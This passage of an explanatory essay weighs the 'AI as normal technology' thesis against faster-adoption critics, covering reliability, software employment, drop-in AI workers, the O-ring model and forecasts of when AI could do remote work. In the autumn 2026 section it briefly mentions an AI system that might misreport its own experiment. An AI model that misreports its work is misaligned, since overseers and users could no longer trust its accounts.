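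"AI as Normal Technology" divides the path from a discovery to its economic effects into four stages. In bookkeeping, for example, developers first build a model that can read invoices and reason about accounts. Someone then builds a product around it that connects to a firm's ledger and won't pay the same bill twice. In the third stage, bookkeepers learn which tasks they can safely hand over. In the fourth, firms and governments reorganise. They have to decide who signs the accounts, how a practice should charge for work that no longer takes hours, and what an auditor should accept as evidence.

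Different things slow each stage. For products, Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of self-driving cars. Developers needed safer cars to collect data in harder traffic, and they needed that data to make the cars safer, so the process took over two decades. A chess program can go through the same loop in hours by playing against itself. The last stage depends on institutions, which may not change even when the benefit is obvious. Air traffic control, for instance, still relies on mid-20th-century technology.

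Suppose the four stages take 3, 3, 5 and 20 years. If AI could design its own successor overnight, the first stage would disappear, and the total would fall only from 31 years to 28. This is why Narayanan and Kapoor say that neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's mind about their thesis. But this calculation holds only if better models don't shorten the later stages. A model that could learn a firm's software by itself would shorten the second stage too, and one that could run a whole department might make some of the reorganisation unnecessary.

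### Ability without reliability

In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July 2026 keynote at a machine learning conference in Seoul, Narayanan explained why firms hesitate to use AI even when it scores well. His team measured how reliable AI agents are, meaning whether they give consistent results, cope with small changes in their environment, can tell when they have failed, and fail in ways that people can repair. Across about two years of models from three leading companies, accuracy rose steeply, but reliability rose by only five to ten percentage points.

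Suppose two agents each process 70% of invoices correctly. One always succeeds on domestic invoices and always fails on foreign ones, so the firm can give it only the domestic invoices and check nothing. The other fails on a random 30% of all invoices, so someone has to check every one. The tests his team examined would give both agents the same score.

Newer figures often have the same problem. GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of questions correctly five times out of five. It might always get those questions right and always get the others wrong, or it might have a 91% chance of getting any question right on each try, since 0.91 to the fifth power is about 0.62. The first kind of system would be much more useful to an accountant.

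Narayanan thinks an agent can currently have only two of three properties: being general-purpose, doing high-stakes work, and running without supervision. Payroll software does high-stakes work without supervision, but it does only one thing. An accountant can use a general-purpose language model to prepare a client's accounts, which is also high-stakes work, but has to check the results.

### From doing the work to supervising it

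Narayanan and Kapoor's best evidence comes from programming, where AI is strongest and few rules stand in the way. In *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* (2026), they divide the job into three stages. Engineers decide what to build, write and debug the code, and deliver the result, which includes testing it, fitting it into customers' systems and taking responsibility for it. AI has mostly compressed the second stage. They cite a study of 100,000 developers in which AI agents led to eight times as many lines of code but only 30% more releases.

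Narayanan puts the middle layer at perhaps a third of the work. If writing code took no time, each release would take two thirds as long as before, and engineers could make 50% more of them. A 30% rise in releases means each one already takes 23% less time, about 70% of the possible saving. So on these figures, perfect coding agents would add little to what firms already have. For engineers to become ten times as productive, AI would have to take over 90% of the whole job.

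Narayanan and Kapoor expect the engineer to become something like a crane operator, who controls a machine that does the heavy lifting. Supervision takes effort. In one set of records from volunteers, only 44% of the code that agents wrote ended up in what the developers saved. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect a decision to lose its commercial value once AI can make it, because every competitor can then make it too. People would move on to harder decisions.

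That last step is hard to test, because any work people still do can be counted as the harder decisions. It also doesn't show how many people those decisions would need. A firm with 100 engineers might need 20 people to make decisions about its software and take responsibility for it, unless customers wanted five times as much software. Narayanan and Kapoor think demand might grow that much, since the amount of software in the world has grown about a millionfold while engineers became far more productive.

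So far, the employment figures mostly fit Narayanan and Kapoor's view. They cite Federal Reserve economists who found that the number of American software engineers is still growing, though about 3 percentage points a year more slowly than it would have without AI. If that gap held from ChatGPT's release until June 2026, there would be roughly 10% fewer engineers than otherwise. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that some of the missing engineers have become self-employed, a group the method doesn't count. Since March 2025, New York has asked companies to say whether AI contributed to a mass layoff. By late May 2026 only one had said it did, and that company accounted for 46 of the roughly 25,000 workers affected.

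These are good reasons to doubt that coding agents have replaced engineers. They are much weaker support for the title's claim that agents won't, because nobody has yet had an agent that could reliably test its own work and explain it to a customer.

### Is there a threshold at all?

Narayanan and Kapoor reject the idea that AI could cross a line after which the economy suddenly changes. In *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), they contrast AGI with the atomic bomb, which clearly worked and had immediate effects. They expect AGI to differ on both counts because there is no agreed test for it, and because firms would still need products, training, new procedures and laws before they could use it, whatever a laboratory announced.

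They also object to OpenAI's definition, AI that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. In their view, whether AI meets this definition depends on the state of the world as well as on the AI's abilities. Society won't let AI run large medical experiments on people by itself, so AI can't do a medical researcher's whole job, however clever it is. What counts as valuable work also changes, because workers take up new tasks as others become cheap.

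The objection applies less to the remote-work threshold, because crossing it requires a competitive cost, including the cost of setting up the AI and checking its work. A laboratory couldn't cross it just by releasing a better model. A trial that placed AI systems in real remote jobs would also measure many of the obstacles Narayanan and Kapoor have in mind. They are probably right that AI would cross the threshold in different occupations at different times, perhaps in claims handling years before tax law. Still, if AI became good enough for many occupations within a few years, the economic effect could be nearly as abrupt as if it had crossed the threshold in all of them at once.

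Their main concession, made in 2025, was that AI that improves itself might have some sudden effects even if AI spread slowly, and would make their thesis more likely to be wrong. Narayanan was firmer in a keynote a year later. He accepts that laboratories may build AI that designs its successor, but denies that this would immediately put people out of work. He expects such AI to improve its successors in ways computers can check, such as speed, and to do less for creativity, which nobody knows how to test.

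### A new employee instead of a new machine

Aschenbrenner's argument about drop-in workers is an objection to the fourth stage. Firms had to rebuild their factories to benefit from electricity, but they already give each new remote employee an email account, a manager and a first assignment. If AI can work with these as a person would, a firm can put it to work on the first day and reorganise later if it wants to.

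Narayanan replies that drop-in electric motors didn't work for factory owners. But an office could immediately save much more on pay than those owners saved on coal. Narayanan and Kapoor's better objection is that a firm still has to test a new system and fit it into its work, even if it is sold as a drop-in replacement.

When employers hire a person, they also rely on references, contracts, a probation period and the employee's wish to keep the job. They would need something equivalent for AI, including a rule for who pays when it sends a client's accounts to the wrong address. Because AI can be copied, an insurer would have to teach its procedures to only one AI claims handler, whereas it has to train every new human recruit. But the copies would also share mistakes, so an AI system that misreads a new tax rule could spoil the books of every firm that uses it, while a human bookkeeper would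 spoil only one firm's.

Outsourcing is the closest thing to a test so far. AI more or less directly replaced contractors whose work firms had already written down. Most office jobs have no such description. Remote employees usually learn much of the job by asking colleagues and making small mistakes, and current AI models don't keep what they learn this way unless their developers retrain them or someone gives them notes to read.

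### Do the boldest adopters set the pace?

The AI Futures Project, a research group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, published the scenario *AI 2027* two weeks before Narayanan and Kapoor's essay. In the scenario, AI agents surpass people at virtually every task within two years, according to Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn’t magic. It’s just weird* (2025). The group's reply to the essay, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, objects that Narayanan and Kapoor look at the most cautious users, such as hospitals and courts, although the boldest users determine how fast a technology spreads.

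Narayanan and Kapoor point out that organisations making decisions about bail or insurance mostly still use decades-old statistical methods. One hospital tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, missed two thirds of cases. The AI Futures Project answers that managers had to buy such systems and experts had to install them, whereas doctors simply opened ChatGPT. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. The project argues that because AI resembles a person, people can fit it into their work the way a lawyer consults a paralegal.

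Narayanan and Kapoor say that figures like this count access as use. An American Medical Association survey also found that most doctors used AI, but this included transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. Narayanan and Kapoor also report that fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users used its reasoning models on a given day, almost a year after the first came out. They grant that the experience is new, because people had years to get used to the internet before they could afford it, while each new AI feature reaches everyone at once and people have to decide whether to use it.

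The surveys of doctors don't settle much, since a doctor who consults AI still has the job. The AI Futures Project's argument also depends little on ordinary employers, because it expects the important early users to be AI companies, the government and the military. It expects the companies to use AI to build better AI sometime in the next 2 to 10 years, and then to use that better AI to overcome obstacles elsewhere, including bureaucracy. If this is right, slow adoption by insurers and accountants would be a poor guide to what happens next. METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled is consistent with AI helping to build better AI, but nobody has yet shown that the result can overcome obstacles elsewhere.

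### New firms instead of slow ones

Competition could speed up adoption even if most managers are cautious. Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster, argued in a 2025 essay on fully automated firms that AI workers' main advantage would be that firms can copy them. A firm could duplicate its best engineer or manager, and every copy could learn what the others had learned. AI could then spread without old firms adapting, because new firms would take their customers.

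The earlier accounting example shows how this might begin. A traditional practice that spends 40 hours a week on a client at $50 an hour pays $2,000. A new practice that leaves eight tasks to AI needs 16 hours of an accountant's time, including checking, which costs $800. If the AI costs $200 a week, the new practice could charge $1,500 and still make a large profit. The old practice could buy the same AI, but it would have to dismiss or move most of its staff to match the price.

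The new practice would also need clients. If new firms start with 1% of the market and their share grows by 50% a year, they reach half of it in a little under ten years. If their share doubles every year, they need less than six. Online shops also had a cheaper way of doing business, but their share of American retail sales grew by only about 11% a year, from about 2% in 2004 to about 16% in 2024. Unlike online shops, an accounting practice doesn't have to build warehouses, but it does have to persuade people to hand over their books.

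There is little evidence so far. The AI start-ups in Anthropic's interviews could only guess how many employees AI had saved them. Some investors are buying dental and accounting practices to rebuild them around AI, which would also bring them the existing clients. Narayanan and Kapoor say it is too early to tell whether these purchases are more than hype.

Narayanan argues that governments should prevent AI from owning companies and hiring people, because this would be a disaster for democracy and human dignity whatever the AI's goals. This doesn't address the argument about competition, because five accountants who run a thousand AI agents are still in charge of their firm, and the law has no obvious reason to stop them.

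### Why a job can outlast most of its tasks

In 1986 the failure of a rubber seal called an O-ring destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Michael Kremer, who linked population to ideas, used the accident in another 1993 paper to describe work in which one bad part ruins the whole. In such work, the quality of the result is the product of the qualities of the parts, not their sum.

Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb, economists at the University of Toronto, apply this to automation. When AI takes over one task, the worker has more time for the others and does them better. Suppose an analyst spends ten hours on each of four tasks: collecting data, building a spreadsheet, writing a report and advising the client. Assume that quality rises in proportion to time, and call the quality of ten hours' work 1. If AI builds the spreadsheet, the analyst has 13⅓ hours for each remaining task, and the product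 of their qualities rises from 1 to 1.33 × 1.33 × 1.33, or 2.37. The firm therefore gains even if the AI's spreadsheet is less than half as good as the analyst's. For each further task that AI takes over, its work must be better for the firm to gain.

| Tasks AI already does | How good AI must be at the next one to raise output |
|---|---|
| None | 0.42 |
| One | 0.59 |
| Two | 1.0 |
| Three | 4.0 |

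By the end the analyst spends all 40 hours advising clients, so replacing the analyst with an AI that advises only as well as the analyst used to in ten hours would cut output by three quarters. The firm might still accept that loss to save the salary. The example exaggerates the loss, since spending four times as long on advice doesn't make it four times better. But it shows why adding up the tasks that AI can do overstates the number of jobs at risk, and why pay can rise for people who still do the remaining tasks.

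Luis Garicano, an economist at the London School of Economics, makes a related argument about "messy" jobs. A person who does one well-defined task all day, such as entering claims, is easy to replace once AI does it well. A manager who settles disputes between departments, knows whom to call and handles unexpected problems does many small tasks that are hard to separate. Explaining some of them to an AI may take more work than handing them over saves.

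According to an opinion column in ThePrint, Amodei said something similar on stage in 2026, that if AI does 90% of a job, people will do the other 10%, and that this part will expand to fill their time. A year earlier he had warned that half of entry-level office jobs could disappear. In the past, automation has mostly changed jobs rather than eliminated them. Of 270 occupations in the 1950 American census, automation eliminated only one, the elevator operator, though others, such as telegraph operators, disappeared when people stopped wanting the service.

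Pay also depends on which tasks remain. *Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) compares accounting clerks with inventory clerks. When machines take the simple tasks, as they did with accounting clerks, fewer people can do the remaining work, and they earn more. When machines take the expert tasks, as they did with inventory clerks, more people qualify for the job and wages tend to fall.

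All of this helps explain why change is slow before AI can do a whole job, but it is less reassuring about what happens afterwards. In the example, the analyst is most valuable just before AI learns the last task, advising clients. If the AI then gets good enough at that too, the firm suddenly has no reason to keep the analyst. The O-ring argument therefore fits Narayanan and Kapoor's picture until AI can do the whole job, and something closer to Aschenbrenner's after that.

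### What both sides accept

Later in 2025 Narayanan, Kapoor and several people from the AI Futures Project published a joint statement in the magazine *Asterisk*. They agreed that AI will matter at least as much as the internet, that it would soon reach top scores on most existing tests, and that it might still fail at mundane tasks. They also agreed that AI is a normal technology for now, and that "strong AGI" would not be one if it arrived and spread in the near future.

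Strong AGI means, roughly, AI that can replace people in nearly all work. AI that could do remote work and little else would fall between the two cases, so the statement leaves open whether it would be a normal technology. It probably wouldn't seem normal to an accountant, but hospitals would still need nurses and building firms would still need bricklayers.

Many people take a middle view, that AI is a general-purpose technology whose effects will be large but gradual. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises the possibility that Narayanan and Kapoor hold a similar view, since Narayanan seems to allow that AI much like AGI could replace a lot of human labour over several decades. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens argues that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about the labour market in 2035,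 but that AI may change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology. *AI is not normal technology*, a LessWrong post, adds that gradual early effects don't prove that AI will keep behaving like past technologies.

Narayanan and Kapoor warn that mixing their view with that of *AI 2027* can produce something inconsistent, because the two rest on different ideas of cause and effect. But a middle position can be consistent if it gives different answers for different kinds of work. Software and call centres could change within a few years while medicine and auditing take twenty, because these fields differ in their rules and in how serious mistakes are.

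In a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Tawil sorts participants in the debate about jobs by when they expect AI to do many tasks reliably and how much new work they expect the economy to create. Narayanan, Kapoor and Acemoglu are among "the patient", who expect reliable AI to take more than ten years. Amodei and Korinek are among "the alarmed", who expect it within ten years and doubt that the economy will create enough new work. Separating the two questions is useful because someone can expect capable AI soon and still be optimistic about jobs, as the investor Marc Andreessen is.

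### Where they disagree, and what would settle it

The table lists the main points of dispute and what each side could point to if it were right.

| Question | Would favour Narayanan and Kapoor | Would favour their critics |
|---|---|---|
| Will reliability catch up with ability? | AI keeps making unpredictable errors after it reaches top scores | Within a few years, AI makes no more errors on repeated office work than experienced staff |
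| Can AI join a firm as an employee would? | Setup and checking remain most of the cost for years | AI is useful within weeks at firms that have changed nothing else |
| Will people stay to supervise? | Hours of checking per task stop falling | Hours keep falling and mistakes don't rise |
| Who sets the pace? | Clients stay with established firms that adapt slowly | Firms staffed mostly by AI win a large share of a market such as bookkeeping within five years |
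| Does faster AI research matter outside the laboratory? | Models improve faster, but firms take as long as before to use them | Each new generation of models reaches firms' everyday work sooner |
| Does demand keep up? | Employment in exposed occupations grows as their services get cheaper | Output grows while employment shrinks |

The second and fourth are probably the best tests, because they concern what firms do, and changes there would be visible before changes in the national statistics. Fewer hours of checking would be ambiguous on their own, since managers may be getting careless. We can't tell from the growth of Upwork's AI work, for example, whether anyone examined the results.

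Narayanan and Kapoor are also developing their own tests of AI agents into what they call an early warning system, which would detect when agents become able to transform particular fields. They think such abilities are necessary for large effects but not always sufficient. This is reasonable, but it means that no test score alone could count against their view. Evidence against it would have to come mainly from how AI is used.

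### High scores and slow adoption in autumn 2026

Both sides can cite the latest figures. The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in about a year, while the share of work hours in which Americans use AI rose only from about 4.1% to 6.3% in nearly two years. Most large firms in McKinsey's survey still reported no effect on operating profit. Narayanan, who defended his view again in October on The Ezra Klein Show's *Intelligence Isn’t Power* (2026), can argue that AI's abilities rose sharply while the economy barely changed, as his account predicts.

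Aschenbrenner's account also predicts slow adoption at this stage. He expected firms to struggle with AI that needs special workflows and to adopt it quickly only once it can work like an employee. A system that fails most freelance projects, and that might misreport its own experiment, isn't a drop-in worker, so its slow adoption isn't evidence against him.

The figures do count against the stronger claim that rapid gains in ability quickly become rapid gains in output. Here the evidence favours Narayanan and Kapoor, particularly in software, where adoption has met the fewest obstacles. It is much less informative about AI that can do a whole job, because no firm has been able to buy such a system.

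Even the data on use are consistent with both readings. If the share of work hours spent using AI keeps rising by the same number of points each year, it will reach a third in about 2047. If it keeps rising by the same percentage, about 28% a year, it will reach a third in early 2033. Two measurements aren't enough to tell which path use is following, but by the end of 2028 the share would be about 9.4% on the first path and 11.6% on the second.

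## When might it happen, and what do forecasters expect?

Published forecasts range from 2027 to the next century, but hardly any give a date for the remote-work threshold. Some are about AI that can write software, and others are about AI that can do every job, including physical ones. Two people who expect the same progress can therefore give dates decades apart.

### What each date refers to

Habryka's 2023 question about AI replacing people in 99% of fully remote jobs came closest to the threshold. Kokotajlo's median forecast was 4 years (2027), Cotra's was 13 years (2036) and Erdil's was 40 years (2063).

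The best recent match is *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that regularly surveys a panel of AI experts. Panelists considered an AI system on general sale that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, and costs no more than five times as much to run as the human labour. In April and May 2026, the median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If the panel does agree by then, the median year is 2050. Superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, also said 80%, and their median year was 2047.

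This definition is stricter than the remote-work threshold on quality but looser on cost. A system that cost $250 an hour to do the work of a $50-an-hour accountant would qualify, though no firm would buy it for that purpose.

AI researchers gave a similar date for something harder. In a survey of 2,778 of them by the research group AI Impacts, the median date was 2047 for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people, including physical tasks, and 2116 for machines that can do every occupation. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) attributes the gap to the second date also requiring economic deployment. That is doubtful, because the questionnaire told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption, in both cases. Machines that can do every task can do every occupation, so the two dates should be nearly the same. The 69-year difference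 suggests that the answers depend heavily on the wording, which is a reason not to rely on either date. The answers also date from late 2023, and a year earlier the medians were 2060 and 2164.

As of late July 2026, users of the forecasting website Metaculus expected a "weakly general" AI system in August 2028 and the "first general AI system" in October 2032. The definition of the general system requires high test scores, a long Turing test and a robot that can assemble a model car. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* notes that the robot requirement could make meeting this definition harder than doing remote work, but that AI could also meet it without being able to do most remote jobs, because it doesn't require long independent work.

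The AI Futures Project gives the earliest recent dates, but for narrower events. One is the arrival of an "automated coder", meaning AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for this from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030.

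After METR's review of Anthropic came out in November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their forecasts earlier in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. All of them now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows progress. By this they mean that a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, gave even odds that this would happen before 2029. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz agrees that forecasts should move earlier but puts the chance for 2027 somewhat below 50%.

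| Who answered, and when | Event | Median date | Compared with the remote-work threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | Narrower |
| Kokotajlo and Lifland, April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 and mid-2030 | Narrower |
| Metaculus users, July 2026 | First general AI system | October 2032 | Test scores, plus a robot |
| Superforecasters and experts, spring 2026 | Beats top professionals in non-physical work | 2047 and 2050, if before 2100 | Stricter on quality, looser on cost |
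| AI researchers, late 2023 | Every task, or every occupation | 2047 or 2116 | Harder, includes physical work |
| Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil, 2023 | 99% of fully remote jobs | 2027, 2036 and 2063 | Very close, but no cost stated |

### Why the dates are so far apart

Differences in definition explain much, but not all, of the spread in forecasts. Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil answered the same question on the same day, and their medians were still 36 years apart.

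The median expert gave a 50% chance by 2050 and a 75% chance by 2065, assuming the event happens this century. Once the 20% chance that it doesn't is included, the overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5% (0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5), which is around 2057. This calculation treats the panel's medians as one person's opinion, but it shows that quoting "2050" alone overstates the experts' confidence.

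The AI Futures dates are conditional in the other direction, because since August the group has forecast what will happen if AI progresses as fast as is technically feasible. That is a substantial assumption, given that Amodei called this autumn for all the leading developers to slow down, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, according to The Indian Express.

Small changes in the inputs also move the dates a lot. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, describe a simple way to date the automated coder. They take the speed-up that AI gives software engineers, subtract one, and assume that the remainder doubles at a steady rate:

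months to wait = doubling time × log₂[(speed-up needed − 1) ÷ (speed-up today − 1)]

In August, Kokotajlo estimated that the speed-up was 2, that 20 was needed, and that the doubling time was five months. The part of the speed-up above 1 would then have to grow from 1 to 19. That would take 5 × log₂(19), or about 21 months, which gives a date of May 2028. If the speed-up were 1.2, the top of the range in a METR trial that METR thinks understates the benefit, the date would be May 2029. With a speed-up of 2 and a doubling time of ten months, it would be early 2030. The five-month estimate comes partly from surveys of Anthropic's employees and partly from the subjective sense of researchers Kokotajlo respects.

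Forecasts also differ because AI may be able to do a job's individual tasks long before it can do the whole job. In February 2026, Anson Ho of Epoch AI gave even odds that AI could do three of his own tasks by these dates: rebuild a complicated interactive web page by late 2027, move an article from Google Docs onto two websites by mid-2028, and write a newsletter article he would publish by around the end of 2028. He still doesn't expect to lose his job then. If AI gets better than Epoch's staff at preparing podcast questions, for example, the hard part becomes asking good follow-ups during the recording. He thinks people who forecast when AI can do a job by treating it as a list of tasks will usually name a date that is too early.

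### If the Remote Labor Index keeps rising

Welingelichte Kringen rightly treats the Center for AI Safety's claim that AI may soon do all remote work as a forecast rather than a measurement. If the best score on the Remote Labor Index kept doubling every three months, it would pass 100% in early March 2027. Scores can't exceed 100%, so that pace can't continue past then.

A success rate can double repeatedly only while it is low. At 2.5%, AI fails almost every project, so it has plenty of room to improve. At 41.3%, it fails 141 of the 240 projects, and doubling its success rate again in three months would require it to complete 99 of those.

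A more sensible method is to extrapolate the odds, the number of passes divided by the number of failures, because odds can double forever without the score reaching 100%. The best system had 6 passes and 234 failures in October 2025, and 99 passes and 141 failures in November 2026. The odds rose about 27-fold, doubling every 2.6 months. But one model, Claude Fable 5.2, accounts for much of that rise. If we use the next best score, 21.3%, the odds doubled about every 3.6 months.

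| Date | Score doubles every 3 months | Odds double every 2.6 months | Odds double every 3.6 months, without Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2026 | 41% | 41% | 21% |
| May 2027 | 165% | 78% | 46% |
| November 2027 | 661% | 95% | 73% |
| Passes 99% | Early 2027 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2029 |

These dates are extrapolated from about a year of data, and the trend may not continue. The remaining projects may need abilities that improve more slowly, such as keeping dozens of files consistent, so the score could level off well short of 100%. The testers also improved the conditions the AI worked under, which they can't keep doing. Even a score of 99% would show only that AI could finish self-contained freelance projects with a written brief, which is less than holding a job for years.

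### What economists expect if AI advances quickly

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI industry and policy professionals, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. Respondents took eight hours on average. They made forecasts for the American economy, then made them again under each of three scenarios for what AI can do by 2030.

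In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant that can handle half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate scenario, it can handle almost all such jobs that take five days. In the rapid scenario, it surpasses all freelance programmers, customer service agents, paralegals and clerical workers, and robots can help in any home or factory. An ability counts only if AI is as cheap and reliable as people. The rapid scenario is therefore close to crossing the remote-work threshold, plus capable robots. On average, economists gave the rapid scenario a 14% chance, the moderate one 47% and the slow one 39%.

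The table shows median forecasts for 2050. The growth figures are averages for 2045–49.

| | Recent level | Economists, overall | Economists, rapid scenario | AI professionals, rapid scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly GDP growth | 2.4% | 2.5% | 3.5% | 5.3% |
| Adults in the labour force | 62.6% | 58.3% | 55.0% | 54.0% |
| Unemployment | About 4% | 5% | 6% | 8% |
| Labour's share of output | 55.5% | 50% | 45% | 40% |
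| Median household income, after inflation | $80,610 | $93,175 | $100,000 | $95,000 |

No group expected anything near explosive growth. In the economists' rapid scenario, the economy is only 25% larger in 2050 than in their overall forecast. That is well below the 50% to 150% that Barnett's formula gives for remote work alone at plausible values, even though the scenario includes robots. This is partly because, in their written reasons, the economists expect slow adoption, shortages of energy and chips, an ageing population and trade conflicts. Even in the rapid scenario, they expect workers to use AI in only 62% of working hours in 2050, two decades after it has become as cheap and reliable as people. But they were unsure, and their median range for growth in that scenario runs from 1% to 7%.

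Karger and colleagues attribute about 10 million lost jobs to AI in the rapid scenario, roughly half of the fall in the labour force. This forecast conflicts less with Amodei's warning of 10–20% unemployment than it seems to, because most of the effect is on participation, and people who stop looking for work don't count as unemployed.

The main results don't include wages, but the other medians can be used to estimate them roughly. Labour would get 45% of a $54.7 trillion economy in the rapid scenario, compared with 50% of $43.7 trillion overall, so total pay would be about 13% higher in the rapid scenario. The labour force would be smaller, so average pay per person in it would be about 19% higher. Median household income would be only 7% higher. Economists therefore seem to expect that better-paid workers would get most of the gain, or that more households would have nobody in work. AI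 professionals expect faster growth than economists do but a smaller gain for the median household.

Cunningham argued in 2025 that forecasters disagree mainly about how good AI will get, not about economics. But Karger and colleagues found that the economists they surveyed disagreed more about what very capable AI would do to the economy than about how soon it would arrive. The sample is small because only about 3% of the experts they contacted finished the survey, and those who did were younger and more likely to be European than the whole group contacted. Reweighting for experience and continent barely changed the results.

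### How earlier forecasts have done

Forecasts that AI would soon take people's jobs have mostly been too early. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. Hospitals were still competing to hire radiologists in 2025. In 2013 Carl Frey and Michael Osborne estimated that 47% of American employment was at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two, and put the probability for accountants and auditors at 94%. Ten years later the United States had about 20 million more jobs, and more accountants. Like Blinder with offshoring, Frey and Osborne were estimating what firms could do rather than what they would do, but many readers took the 47% as a forecast of job losses.

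Bloom's 2023 warning about call centres and data entry has done better so far. He gave a range of three to five years, which starts in 2026, and firms are already cutting overseas contractors who do this kind of work. But he warned of a "real risk", which is too vague to score as a prediction.

Recent forecasts of what AI can do, by contrast, have tended to be too low. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's experts predicted that AI would reach a time horizon of 3.4 hours on METR's software tasks, at an 80% success rate, by the end of the year. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes. Cotra (2026) describes a similar mistake in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. In January she had predicted a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of 2026, at a 50% success rate.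 By early March a new model was already at about 12 hours, up from about five, and she called her forecasts much too conservative. She also warned that the new estimate was very noisy, with a 95% range of 5 to 66 hours.

Ryan Greenblatt, another close observer of AI research, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, according to Mowshowitz. METR's findings at Anthropic suggest a factor of about 1.6 from AI alone.

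Events have moved somewhat more slowly than the *AI 2027* scenario predicted. In August, the AI Futures Project judged that they were moving at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace, up from roughly 65% in April. But if METR's November estimate is correct, the speed-up from AI is five months ahead of the scenario. The AI Futures Project is grading its own predictions, but it publishes the details, which few forecasters do.

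These are mostly forecasts of test results, and the technology writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the tests are misleading. He compared METR's trend with data from OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI. At OpenAI, the length of the real research tasks that AI completes 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the trend implied. If he is right, a forecaster could predict METR's next result perfectly and still expect AI to take over paid work sooner than it will.

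One of the economists' forecasts can already be checked against data. They expected workers to use generative AI in about 10% of working hours by 2030, or 24% in the rapid scenario. Bick, Blandin and Deming's tracker showed 6.3% in the second quarter of 2026. That share would reach 11% by the start of 2030 if it rises steadily, or 15% if the growth compounds. The comparison is rough because the economists' survey started from a slightly lower figure for 2024 than the tracker did, but use so far is close to what they expected and well short of their rapid scenario.
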